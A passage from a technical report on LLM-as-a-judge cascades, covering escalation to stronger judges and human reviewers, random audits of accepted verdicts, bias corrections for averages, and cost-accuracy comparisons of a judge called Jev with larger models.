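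The formula given for the updates also has a problem. It counts every handed-over question as an error and then adds the 0.1, so a system that followed it exactly would never hand over a question. The experiments may have used a corrected form.

As noted in connection with learned deferral, a system that learns from handovers gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study this situation theoretically, using a system that can either pay an expert for a label or guess and never learn whether it was right. Chang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeDebate*, report that adjusting thresholds during use gave a relative improvement in accuracy of 21% to 52% over fixed policies. The size of such a gain depends heavily on how good the fixed thresholds were.

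### Searching the web before asking a person

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact, and looking the fact up is cheaper than asking a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a cascade around this idea in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, without a reference answer. If it is unsure, the system searches the web for the question and gives the same judge the top three results. If the judge is still unsure, the system flags the case for human review.

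They tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on answers from two models, using 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They used half of the questions to set the two thresholds and the other half to test them, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The table shows the share of cases left for people when the 8-billion-parameter judge Qwen3-8B graded answers from a model of the same type.

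| Dataset | No search, 20% errors allowed | With search, 20% allowed | With search, 10% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 41% | 0% | 37% |
| Natural Questions | 93% | 18% | 98% |
| PopQA | 97% | 0% | 13% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 26% | 96% |

Search greatly reduces the work left for people if the operator can accept an error rate of 20%. With a limit of 10%, people would have to judge almost every case in two of the datasets. With a limit of 5%, they would have to judge 88% of the cases in TriviaQA and nearly all of those in the other datasets.

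Most of the improvement comes from better information. On PopQA, the judge was right on 44% of answers without search and 88% with it, so it could have met the 20% limit by searching every time. The first stage only reduces the number of searches, by an amount that depends on the judge. On TriviaQA at the 20% limit, the 14-billion-parameter judge settled 45% of cases without searching, and the 4-billion-parameter judge settled 9%. Search also made the judges less sure in 14% to 29% of cases.

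Unlike Jung and colleagues, who hold each judge to the target separately, Badshah and colleagues choose both thresholds together and apply the error limit to all accepted verdicts. However, their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the procedure searches many pairs for the one that settles the most cases. They offer a stricter version that corrects for this search. In the main tests, the average error rate stayed within the limit in every combination, but the guarantee is that 95% of runs will stay within it, and an average can't show whether they did.

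Search results change, so they repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later. More than half of the pages were different, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rate within the limit, and coverage changed by no more than six points.

The definition of a correct verdict mattered more. Another language model produced the reference labels by comparing each answer with the known correct ones. When the researchers instead required an exact match in wording, the share of Natural Questions cases that the 14-billion-parameter judge could settle at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero. A strict matching rule marks many good verdicts as errors, and reviewers would have to handle all the cases the judge could no longer settle. As in the previous study, the researchers excluded the flagged cases instead of having people review them.

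### Two deployed pipelines

Content moderation has used cascades on so much content that people can review only a tiny fraction of it. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) describes a mix of human review and machine learning as the typical approach in brand safety, which classifies content by whether it meets advertisers' standards. Google and TikTok have published pipelines in which the first stages filter out nearly all cases.

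*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google checks image ads against its policy on sexual content. The pipeline processed 400 million images collected over 30 days. Methods that need little compute selected likely violations, removed duplicates and inactive ads, and picked a varied sample from the rest. This left about 400,000 images, or roughly 13,000 a day, for a large language model to review. The system then copied the model's labels to near-duplicate images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. It also used the labelled images to find candidates for the next round.

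The pipeline labelled about twice as many images as an earlier model, with higher precision (the share of flagged images that break the policy). It helped remove more than 15% of views of image ads that broke the policy.

TikTok's system is similar. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and removes 97.5% of the traffic. A language model that can process video judges the rest. The cascade needs 1.5% of the computing required to run the model on every video. In live tests on 12 types of violation, the number of moderation actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. The researchers trained and tested the model on videos that had passed the first stage, which is the remedy for adverse selection described earlier.

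People are not the last stage in either description. At Google, policy experts write the model's questions and test them on a small labelled set, and past human labels help find candidates. At TikTok, annotators choose some of the high-risk examples and label the training and test data. Volume is an obvious reason. If TikTok received 100 million videos in a day, its first stage would still leave 2.5 million. Even at Google, sending 1% of the language model's verdicts to people would mean about 130 reviews a day for a single policy.

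A human verdict is more valuable when the operator also applies it to other cases. If each verdict covers a group of 50 near-duplicates, one review can correct 50 errors, but a reviewer's mistake also affects all 50 cases. The operator should therefore multiply the expected gain from a review by the number of cases that will share its verdict.

### Should reviewers see the earlier verdicts?

The main argument for showing reviewers the judges' verdicts is that it speeds up review. A judge's explanation can identify the line where a program fails or the sentence that contradicts the evidence, and reviewers can confirm an error faster than they can find one. The same number of reviewers can then check more cases.

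The main argument against showing reviewers the strong judge's verdict is that they may copy it instead of checking it. Suppose they copy it on a fifth of cases, whether or not it is right. Those reviews change nothing, so the average gain per review falls by a fifth. Seeing the verdict would then have to shorten reviews by at least a fifth for reviewers to correct as many errors per hour as they would without it, and by more if the extra cases they have time for benefit less from review.

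Copying also biases the labels that operators use to set thresholds. If the strong judge is right on 60% of the escalated cases and reviewers copy its verdict on a fifth of those cases, the judge will appear to be right on 68%, even if the reviewers make no other mistakes. The operator may then trust it with more cases. The blind hand check in the Jev study avoided this problem.

How much of the judge's output reviewers should see depends on the task. For code or mathematics, reviewers can check the judge's stated reason, so showing it is likely to help. For questions of tact or tone, there may be nothing to check, and the verdict mainly adds pressure to agree. Operators can also show the evidence without the verdict, such as the web pages a judge retrieved, or have reviewers record their own view before they see the judge's. Operators could measure how often reviewers copy the verdicts,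 and how much time the verdicts save, by hiding them in a random half of cases.

### When people disagree

People agree less often on the cases that a cascade leaves to them. In the test by Jung and colleagues, which had three to five annotators per case, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on cases the cascade left undecided, compared with 90.2% on cases it settled. The two groups of cases did not differ significantly in the replies' shared wording or gap in length, so there is no sign that these surface features explain which cases the cascade left undecided.

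These shares make agreement look higher than it is. With three annotators and two possible answers, at least two always agree, so three people answering by coin toss would score 0.75 on average. If every case had three annotators, a score of 0.815 would mean that two annotators chosen at random agree on 63% of the undecided cases, compared with 80% of the settled ones.

A single review of such a case is therefore weak evidence of what most people would say. If each reviewer has a 75% chance of giving the majority view, a majority vote of three reviewers would match that view 84% of the time. The operator can get the same result with an average of about 2.4 reviews per case, instead of 3, by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree.

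When review capacity is fixed, however, extra opinions on one case leave another without a review. If the strong judge is right on 55% of these cases, 100 single reviews correct a net 20 errors. Using the same 100 reviews for majority verdicts covers about 42 cases and corrects a net 12. Single reviews therefore reduce total errors more, but repeated reviews make more sense for the small set of labels used to choose thresholds.

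A majority vote gives the single verdict that a pass/fail benchmark needs, but it discards the size of the split. Keeping the individual votes can help calibrate a model judge's confidence later. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of individual annotators' choices instead of majority choices, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.062 to 0.039 on summaries and from 0.106 to 0.095 on chatbot replies. Its ability to rank right verdicts above wrong ones barely changed.

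The best response also depends on why people disagree. If one reviewer misread the reply, a third opinion will usually settle the case. If the reviewers interpreted the criterion differently, as two people might with "see someone soon" in the chest-pain example, rewriting it will help with every later case too. If their tastes differ, more reviews will only measure the split more precisely, and recording a tie may be better.

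## Checking the verdicts nobody reviewed

Human reviewers in a cascade see only the cases where the models' confidence is low, so their labels don't measure the accuracy of the verdicts the cascade accepted. In the example from the first section, the small judge settled 700 of 1,000 cases and got 35 of them wrong. If it had got 140 wrong, the reviewers would have received the same 100 cases and recorded the same labels.

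### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they rarely learn which patients with a normal scan are ill. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical screening programme.

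| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Ill among those biopsied | Estimated ill in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 illnesses, or 91%. The correction applies the illness rate found in each group to everyone in that group. By this estimate, the scan detected 67 of 117 illnesses, or 57%.

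In a cascade, an accepted verdict is like a normal scan, and a human review is like a biopsy. The correction works only if people check some of the accepted verdicts and the choice of which to check is unrelated to whether they are wrong. An operator who checks accepted verdicts only after a user complains will probably overestimate the error rate.

The correction is also unstable when the check finds few errors. With one ill patient among the 40 instead of two, the estimated detection rate rises from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the definitive test, mostly those with high screening results. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates from five runs ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. An operator who estimates a judge's AUROC mainly from escalated cases can expect similar errors.

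### Random audits

In a random audit, people rejudge a random sample of the accepted verdicts. Reviewers should receive these cases mixed in with the escalated ones and without the judge's verdict, so that they don't treat them as already settled. Audits take reviewers' time away from doubtful cases, but a team that audits ten cases a day has 300 after a month.

If an audit of n verdicts finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is the rate p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

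(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an audit of 300 verdicts finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of audited verdicts gives nearly the same limit. An audit of 30 verdicts with no errors only shows that the rate is below about 10%, and lowering the limit to about 0.1% takes 3,000.

A judge's true error rate has to be well below the limit for an audit to have a good chance of finding no errors. An audit of 300 verdicts would find no errors only 22% of the time if the true rate were 0.5%, and 74% of the time if it were 0.1%.

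If an audit finds 5 errors in 100 verdicts, the exact 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Among 700 accepted verdicts, that is 11 to 79 errors. The usual textbook formula gives 5% plus or minus 4.3 points, which puts both ends too low. If the audit finds no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however small the audit was. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against this formula for small samples, and against bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the same few cases.

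These intervals are valid only if the operator fixes the audit size in advance. An operator who checks the results every day and stops when they look good will report a rate that is too low. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that stay valid no matter when the operator stops.

Reviewers' own mistakes also affect the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an audit measures disagreement with the reviewer, which is not the same as error. Let e be the judge's true error rate, s the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn, and f the share of right verdicts that they overturn by mistake. The audit then finds an error rate of

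e·s + (1 − e)·f

If s is 90% and f is 2%, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of about 3.4%. Even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 2% of the time, so a second opinion on every overturned verdict is worth getting. The formula fails if the judge and the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because the same well-written reply misleads both.

### Uniform and weighted audits

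A uniform audit gives every accepted verdict the same chance of being checked. A weighted audit checks some kinds of cases more often because errors in them are more likely or more harmful. The operator then has to weight each result by the inverse of that case's chance of being audited.

Suppose 600 of the 700 accepted verdicts concern ordinary chat and 100 concern code. The operator audits one in ten chat verdicts and half of the code verdicts.

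| Type | Accepted | Audited | Errors found | Each error represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 600 | 60 | 2 | 10 verdicts | 20 |
| Code | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 verdicts | 20 |
| Total | 700 | 110 | 12 | | 40 |

The estimated error rate is 40 in 700, or 5.7%. Without the weights, it would be 12 in 110, or 10.9%. A uniform audit of 110 verdicts would need no weights but would include only about 16 code cases, too few to judge how serious the problem with code is.

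An operator who doesn't know where the errors are can start with a small pilot. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked 350 LinkedIn records that a language model had labelled. It estimated that 91% of the bias from labelling errors came from records the model should have flagged but hadn't, so its method directed the next round of checks to unflagged records. Pilots can mislead, though. In a synthetic test with 400 checks, the method estimated this share at 45% when it was 12%.

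Another common idea is to run a second judge and have people check the cases where the two disagree. This finds errors efficiently, but it can't measure the error rate because it misses every case where both judges are wrong. On 1,500 RewardBench pairs, Li and colleagues found 54 that only GPT-6 Astra got right and 60 that only Jev got right. GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy implies that both were wrong on about 52 more. Checking all 114 disagreements would find about half of Jev's errors. The other half are among the 1,386 pairs where the judges agree. The operator would take the error rate on those pairs to be zero, when it is actually 3.8%.

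The problem is worse among the verdicts that Jev gave with a confidence of exactly 1, where checking disagreements would find at most two of roughly 51 errors. A random audit can also catch errors on which the judges agree. In a simulation in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference*, every judge failed on the same 8% of cases, but the intervals remained valid because they rely on the random choice of cases, not on the judges' accuracy. An operator can do both by checking every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.

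People can also use audits to correct labels as they go. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes how to choose which of a model's labels to check so that the error rate of the final labels stays near a target, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. On four labelling tasks, the error rate generally stayed close to the target, although it was somewhat above the target on ImageNet with the method that needed the fewest checks.

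### Right verdicts and right averages

A cascade is designed to reach the right verdict on each case, which moderation decisions and training rewards require. Evaluations often need only an average or a ranking, and a cascade that is very accurate on individual cases can still get the ranking wrong.

Suppose model A truly wins 480 of 1,000 comparisons with model B. The cascade accepts 700 verdicts, of which 35 are wrong, all in A's favour. People judge the other 300 and get them all right. Then

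A's apparent wins = true wins + errors in A's favour − errors in B's favour = 480 + 35 − 0 = 515

Model A wrongly appears to be better, even though 96.5% of the verdicts are right. If a less accurate cascade made 100 errors, 50 in each direction, they would cancel out. A would appear to win 480 comparisons, and the ranking would be correct. One-sided errors are plausible whenever one model writes in a style that misleads the judge.

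Collecting more verdicts makes this worse. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 3 points, so 51.5% is not clearly above half. With 10,000 comparisons and the same error rates, A would still appear to win 51.5%, but the margin would be only 1 point, so the wrong result would look statistically significant. Arawjo therefore advises researchers never to run significance tests on a judge's raw scores, even if the judge agrees well with people.

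*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can agree with people on most cases and still rank models in the wrong order. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of cases, its errors can raise or lower a model's score by up to 1 − r. Two separately scored models are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 96.5% agreement, the gap must exceed 7 percentage points. For models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

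They also prove that a weak judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades other models on 100 yes/no questions by comparing their answers with its own, of which 80 are right. It will mark a model wrong on every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong. One model gets the judge's 80 and 10 others right, so its true score is 90. It agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 10 that both get wrong, so its apparent score is also 90. A better model gets the 80 and 15 others right, so its true score is 95, but its apparent score is only 85 because it agrees with the judge on the 80 and on just 5 that both get wrong.

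### Correcting the average

A random audit can correct A's score without correcting every verdict. The procedure for the 1,000 comparisons is as follows:

1. Count A's wins according to the cascade, which gives 515.
2. Audit each accepted verdict with a known probability, here one in four. This takes about 175 reviews.
3. For each audited case, record −1 if the cascade wrongly gave A the win, +1 if it wrongly gave B the win, and 0 if it was right.
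4. Divide each of these numbers by that case's chance of being audited, so that every error found counts four times.
5. Add the results to the cascade's count. An audit that finds 9 errors gives 515 − 36 = 479.

As a formula, with f for the cascade's verdict (1 if A wins), y for the human verdict and π for the chance of an audit,

corrected wins = sum of f over all cases + sum of (y − f)/π over audited cases

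*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this estimator, divided by the number of cases, to combine model predictions with selectively collected labels. When every case has the same chance of being audited, it reduces to the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which takes the average prediction on a large set and subtracts the average prediction error on a small labelled one. That method builds on older survey sampling techniques and needs no assumption about the model's accuracy. A bad judge widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

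The variance formula in Zrnic and Candès gives the precision of the correction. If the operator cares only about these 1,000 comparisons, each wrong verdict adds 1/π − 1 to the variance of the corrected count, and right verdicts add nothing. The table gives the resulting 95% margins of error, in wins. The last column gives the margin if the operator ignored the models and had people judge the same total number of cases, chosen at random from all 1,000.

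| Chance of audit | Audits | Human labels, including the 300 escalated cases | Margin with correction | Margin with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 70 | 370 | ±35 | ±40 |
| 1 in 4 | 175 | 475 | ±20 | ±33 |
| 1 in 2 | 350 | 650 | ±12 | ±23 |

With 70 audits, the corrected score averages 480 but is too imprecise to show which model won. Reducing the margin of error to 20 wins, the gap between A and a tie, takes about 175 audits. Even then, the result applies only to these 1,000 comparisons. Generalising to other prompts adds a sampling error of about 31 wins, so even full human review of this set could not show that A is the worse model in general.

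Auditing a larger share of the verdicts where the operator expects errors can reduce the margin if the guess is correct. Suppose 30 of the 35 errors are among 250 verdicts that favor the more elaborate reply. Auditing half of these 250 and one in nine of the other 450 again takes 175 reviews, and the margin falls from 20 to 16 wins. If 30 of the errors are instead among the other 450, the margin grows to 31 wins, but the estimate is unbiased in both cases.

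Zrnic and Candès suggest auditing in proportion to the model's uncertainty, which for a yes/no question is twice the smaller of the two probabilities. With a judge such as Jev, a verdict with a confidence of exactly 1 would then have no chance of an audit, so the correction would miss every error among those verdicts. Giving every case a minimum chance of an audit prevents this, but the minimum shouldn't be too low, because at 2% a single error found would change the count by 50.

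The correction also leaves most wrong verdicts in place. An audit that finds 9 of the 35 errors gives a good estimate of A's score, but a developer who used the verdicts as training rewards would still be training on the other 26 errors.

### Corrections that need fewer new labels

Auditing every comparison separately is expensive, so operators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Let p be the share of replies that the judge passes, q1 the share of good replies that it passes, and q0 the share of bad replies that it fails. The estimated true share of good replies is

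(p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If a judge passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, and passes 60% overall, the estimated share of good replies is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. The formula still works on a new set with a different share of good replies if q0 and q1 stay the same.

The error rates may change when the model under evaluation changes. Suppose the operator measured the cascade's errors on two evenly matched models and found 3.5% wrong in each direction. The formula then corrects A's apparent 51.5% to (0.515 − 0.035)/0.93 = 51.6%. A still appears to win, because the formula assumes errors in both directions, while all the errors here favour A.

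*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using the judge's error rates on one model's answers for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it uses labeled answers from each model being evaluated, but those labels have to be collected.

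Operators can also try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long replies, without estimating the judge's errors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can make the results worse when longer replies really are better. On a task with seven answers per prompt, the method found 58% of the top two answers without a length correction and 52% with one.

### How many human labels a judge can save

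Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can help to estimate a model's average score. They measure the benefit as the factor by which the judge's verdicts multiply the effective number of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, then

factor ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²)

Their main result is that if a judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. A study that needed 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge adds.

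The limit applies even when the judge and people usually agree. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge passes 855 of the correct answers and 55 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with people on 90% of cases. But half of the 90 answers it fails are correct, so its fails are a poor guide to the model's mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.18 and the factor is 1.21, which saves about 18% of the labels.

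The limit depends on the judge and people both giving yes/no scores, the operator choosing cases for human labelling uniformly at random, and the estimate being unbiased. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that return probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. The most important condition is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

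This condition often fails for comparisons between two models. A's true win rate is 48%, far below the accuracy of a judge that is right 96.5% of the time. If that judge's errors followed the same pattern as in the example, ρ² would be 0.87 and the factor could exceed 7. For two evenly matched models and a judge whose errors favour neither, the factor passes 2 when agreement exceeds about 85%. Dorner and colleagues measured factors close to 2 but never above it on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time. On MMLU with yes/no scores, the factor exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit depends on the gap between the judge and the models it evaluates, and both are stronger today.

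Later work has mostly refined the advice or studied different conditions. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, the level at which the factor can reach 1.67, and collecting at least 15 human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more human ratings on the types of case where the judge predicts them poorly. The limit of 2 doesn't directly apply to this method because the sampling isn't uniform. Zrnic and Candès had already reported needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, but on surveys, census data and proteins. Dorner and colleagues tried sampling separately within groups of cases and found that, for the strongest models, a judge still rarely exceeded a factor of 2.

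The saving can be smaller still when an operator compares two versions of one model on the same tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that it depends on two correlations: r, between the versions' true results, and r_ε, between the judge's errors on them. Relative to the noise from the judge's errors, the signal changes by a factor of

(1 − r)/(1 − r_ε)

Two versions usually succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so r is high and little signal remains in the difference between their scores. If r is 0.8 and r_ε is 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. A judge that would double the effective number of labels for estimating each version's score would then multiply that number by only 1.25 for estimating the difference.

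## Cost and accuracy compared with single judges and full human review

Whether a cascade saves money depends on what the operator would have used instead. The cascade in the first section's example cost 88% less than full human review but more than twice as much as the strong judge alone. A fair test should compare a cascade with several alternatives, using the same cases and labels for all of them.

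The useful options lie on the cost-accuracy frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option is at least as accurate for less money, or more accurate for the same money. A judge that is right on 90% of cases and costs $5 per 1,000 cases is off the frontier if another is right on 91% and costs $4 per 1,000.

Each of the cascade's own judges, working alone, gives the first two points to compare. Random escalation gives the points between them. If the two judges are right on shares a1 and a2 of all cases, sending a random share s to the fallback judge gives an accuracy of

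a1 + s·(a2 − a1)

Sending a random share of cases to the stronger judge gives an average cost and accuracy on a straight line between those of the two judges. This requires no confidence score, so a score is useful only if it lifts the cascade above that line. The two methods should be compared at equal spending, because doubtful cases are often longer and the same money would cover more random ones.

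The best single judge may be a model outside the cascade, and reports leave out a comparison with it more often than any other comparison. Comparing the cascade with full human review also matters whenever the cascade ends with human reviewers.

### The break-even escalation rate

A two-stage cascade costs c1 + e1·c2 per case, and the fallback judge alone costs c2. The cascade is cheaper when

c1 + e1·c2 < c2, or equivalently e1 < 1 − c1/c2

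Jev costs about $0.088 per 1,000 pairs when it judges each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 Astra costs $12.18. A cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra is therefore cheaper than GPT-6 Astra alone if it escalates fewer than 99.3% of pairs. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, at $0.78 for both orders, the cascade is cheaper if it escalates fewer than 93.6%.

The formula assumes that the fallback judge costs as much to run on an escalated case as on any other. If it doesn't, e1 should be the escalated cases' share of what it would cost to run the fallback judge on every case. Costs per case can differ a lot. The fees Li and colleagues report imply that GPT-6 Astra cost almost three times as much on a JudgeBench pair as on a RewardBench pair.

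### What the Jev cascades cost

Li and colleagues tested a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra in two ways. First, they chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs, froze it, and replayed the cascade on 1,610 other pairs that both models had already judged. The second test was the live one described earlier, which used two new sets of pairs, one from PPE, a benchmark for reward models, and one from a part of JudgeBench they had not used before.

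| Pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6 Astra's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both, frozen threshold (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE, live (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| New JudgeBench pairs, live (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
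| Both, live (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The cascade saves less money as the first-stage judge gets weaker. It saved nearly three-quarters of the fee where Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but 9% on the new JudgeBench pairs, where Jev was 24 points less accurate.

The combined figures depend on the mix of cases. JudgeBench supplies only 17% of the 1,610 pairs but about 37% of GPT-6 Astra's bill, which is why the cascade escalated 31.5% of pairs but cost 41.4% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone. The researchers also ran the cascade live, with the same models and threshold, on 510 of these pairs, 53% of them from JudgeBench. The cascade was right on 92.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra on 93.1%, and the cascade cost 57% as much. Operators should therefore estimate the saving from their own mix of easy and hard cases.

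On RewardBench, the cascade was 1.3 points more accurate than its fallback judge, GPT-6 Astra, used alone. The two can differ only on the 75% of pairs that Jev kept, so Jev must have been about 1.7 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra on those pairs. Faulty labels may explain part of this lead. In the hand check of 400 RewardBench pairs, using human verdicts instead of the labels shifted the comparison between the two judges by 1.7 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour. It is safer to conclude that the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench for about a quarter of the fee.

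### Random escalation at equal spend

Li and colleagues compared the cascade with random escalation on all 4,850 cases from the three main benchmarks, again with a threshold of 0.9. The last column shows what both methods cost as a share of GPT-6 Astra's cost.

| Benchmark | Jev alone | Random escalation | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Share of fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.9% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 92.5% | 26% |
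| JudgeBench | 81.0% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 66% |
| HaluEval | 87.3% | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 20% |
| All three | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 33% |

Using Jev's confidence to decide which cases to escalate raised accuracy by 1.2 points overall and 3.3 points on JudgeBench, compared with spending the same money on escalating cases at random. The cascade escalated 23% of cases to GPT-6 Astra. At random, nearly a third of cases could have been escalated for the same cost.

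On JudgeBench, escalating pairs at random gains 8 of the 11.3 points by which the cascade improves on Jev. Most of the improvement therefore comes from paying for a much better judge on two-thirds of the pairs. Comparing a cascade only with its first-stage judge would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to the confidence score.

### Cheaper fallbacks and the best single judge

GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive judge in the study but not the most accurate overall. On the same 4,850 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol alone was right 91.1% of the time at about half the cost. A cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol was right 91.2% of the time and cost $1.30 per 1,000 judgments, 17% of the $7.60 that GPT-6 Astra cost on these cases.

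Only part of that 83% saving comes from the cascade. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol lowers the cost from $7.60 to about $3.80, and running Jev first lowers it to $1.30. The cascade costs about two-thirds less than the better single judge, with almost the same accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that a cascade starting with Jev saved money on rubric criteria but barely beat the best single judge.

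The next table compares several options on the 1,610 pairs from the frozen test. Each single judge's cost is its price on a separate panel of 120 judgments. Each cascade's cost is the fallback judge's price times the share of that judge's fee that the cascade paid, so these costs are approximate.

| Option | Accuracy | Approximate cost per 1,000 pairs | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone, both orders | 90.9% | $0.09 | Yes |
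| Jev, then Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | $0.66 | Yes |
| Jev, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | $1.28 | Yes |
| Jev, then Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.0% | $2.11 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 93.0% | $5.04 | No |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | 93.4% | $5.04 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 93.0% | $6.09 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 92.5% | $12.18 | No |

None of the three large judges is on the cost-accuracy frontier when used alone. But although the cascade to GPT-6 Astra compares very well with GPT-6 Astra alone, it costs about as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and is only 0.4 points more accurate than Gemini, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

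In the table, moving from Jev alone to the cascade with GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 20 more correct verdicts per 1,000, at an added cost of 6 cents for each extra correct verdict. Moving from the Gemini cascade to the GPT-6 Astra cascade gives four more per 1,000, at about 73 cents each, so it makes sense only if an error costs more than that.

Most of these pairs are easy, and the ranking would change on harder ones. The cascade to GPT-5.6 Sol uses a threshold of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. An operator whose cases resemble JudgeBench would need a stricter threshold, which would make the cascade more expensive.

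### Choosing the first-stage judge

A cheap model is not necessarily a good first-stage judge. Li and colleagues put different models in front of GPT-6 Astra, which served as the fallback judge, and chose each threshold by the same rule. The table gives each cascade's accuracy relative to GPT-6 Astra alone, in percentage points, and its cost as a share of GPT-6 Astra's fee. The last two models ran on the researchers' own hardware, and their cost figures exclude the cost of running it.

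| First-stage judge | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench fee | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +1.3 | 27% | −0.7 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.1 | 62% | −0.7 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +1.2 | 16% | −7.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.4 | 14% | −4.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +0.3 | 45% | −0.4 | 81% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | +2.8 | 22% | −6.7 | 66% |

GPT-4.1 mini saved almost nothing on JudgeBench, mainly because its confidence reached the threshold on only 8.1% of the pairs. The cascade escalated the other 91.9%, just below the break-even rate of 93.6%. GPT-4.1 mini's own price, which added about 6% of GPT-6 Astra's fee, was a smaller factor.

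GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem, settling most JudgeBench pairs but getting too many of them wrong. Averaging over both benchmarks would hide this, because RewardBench supplies most of the pairs. Of these judges, only Jev had a cascade that stayed within two points of GPT-6 Astra and saved at least 30% of the fee on each benchmark. This comparison was run after the main results were known, so it shows that Jev suits this role among the models tested, but another model might do better.

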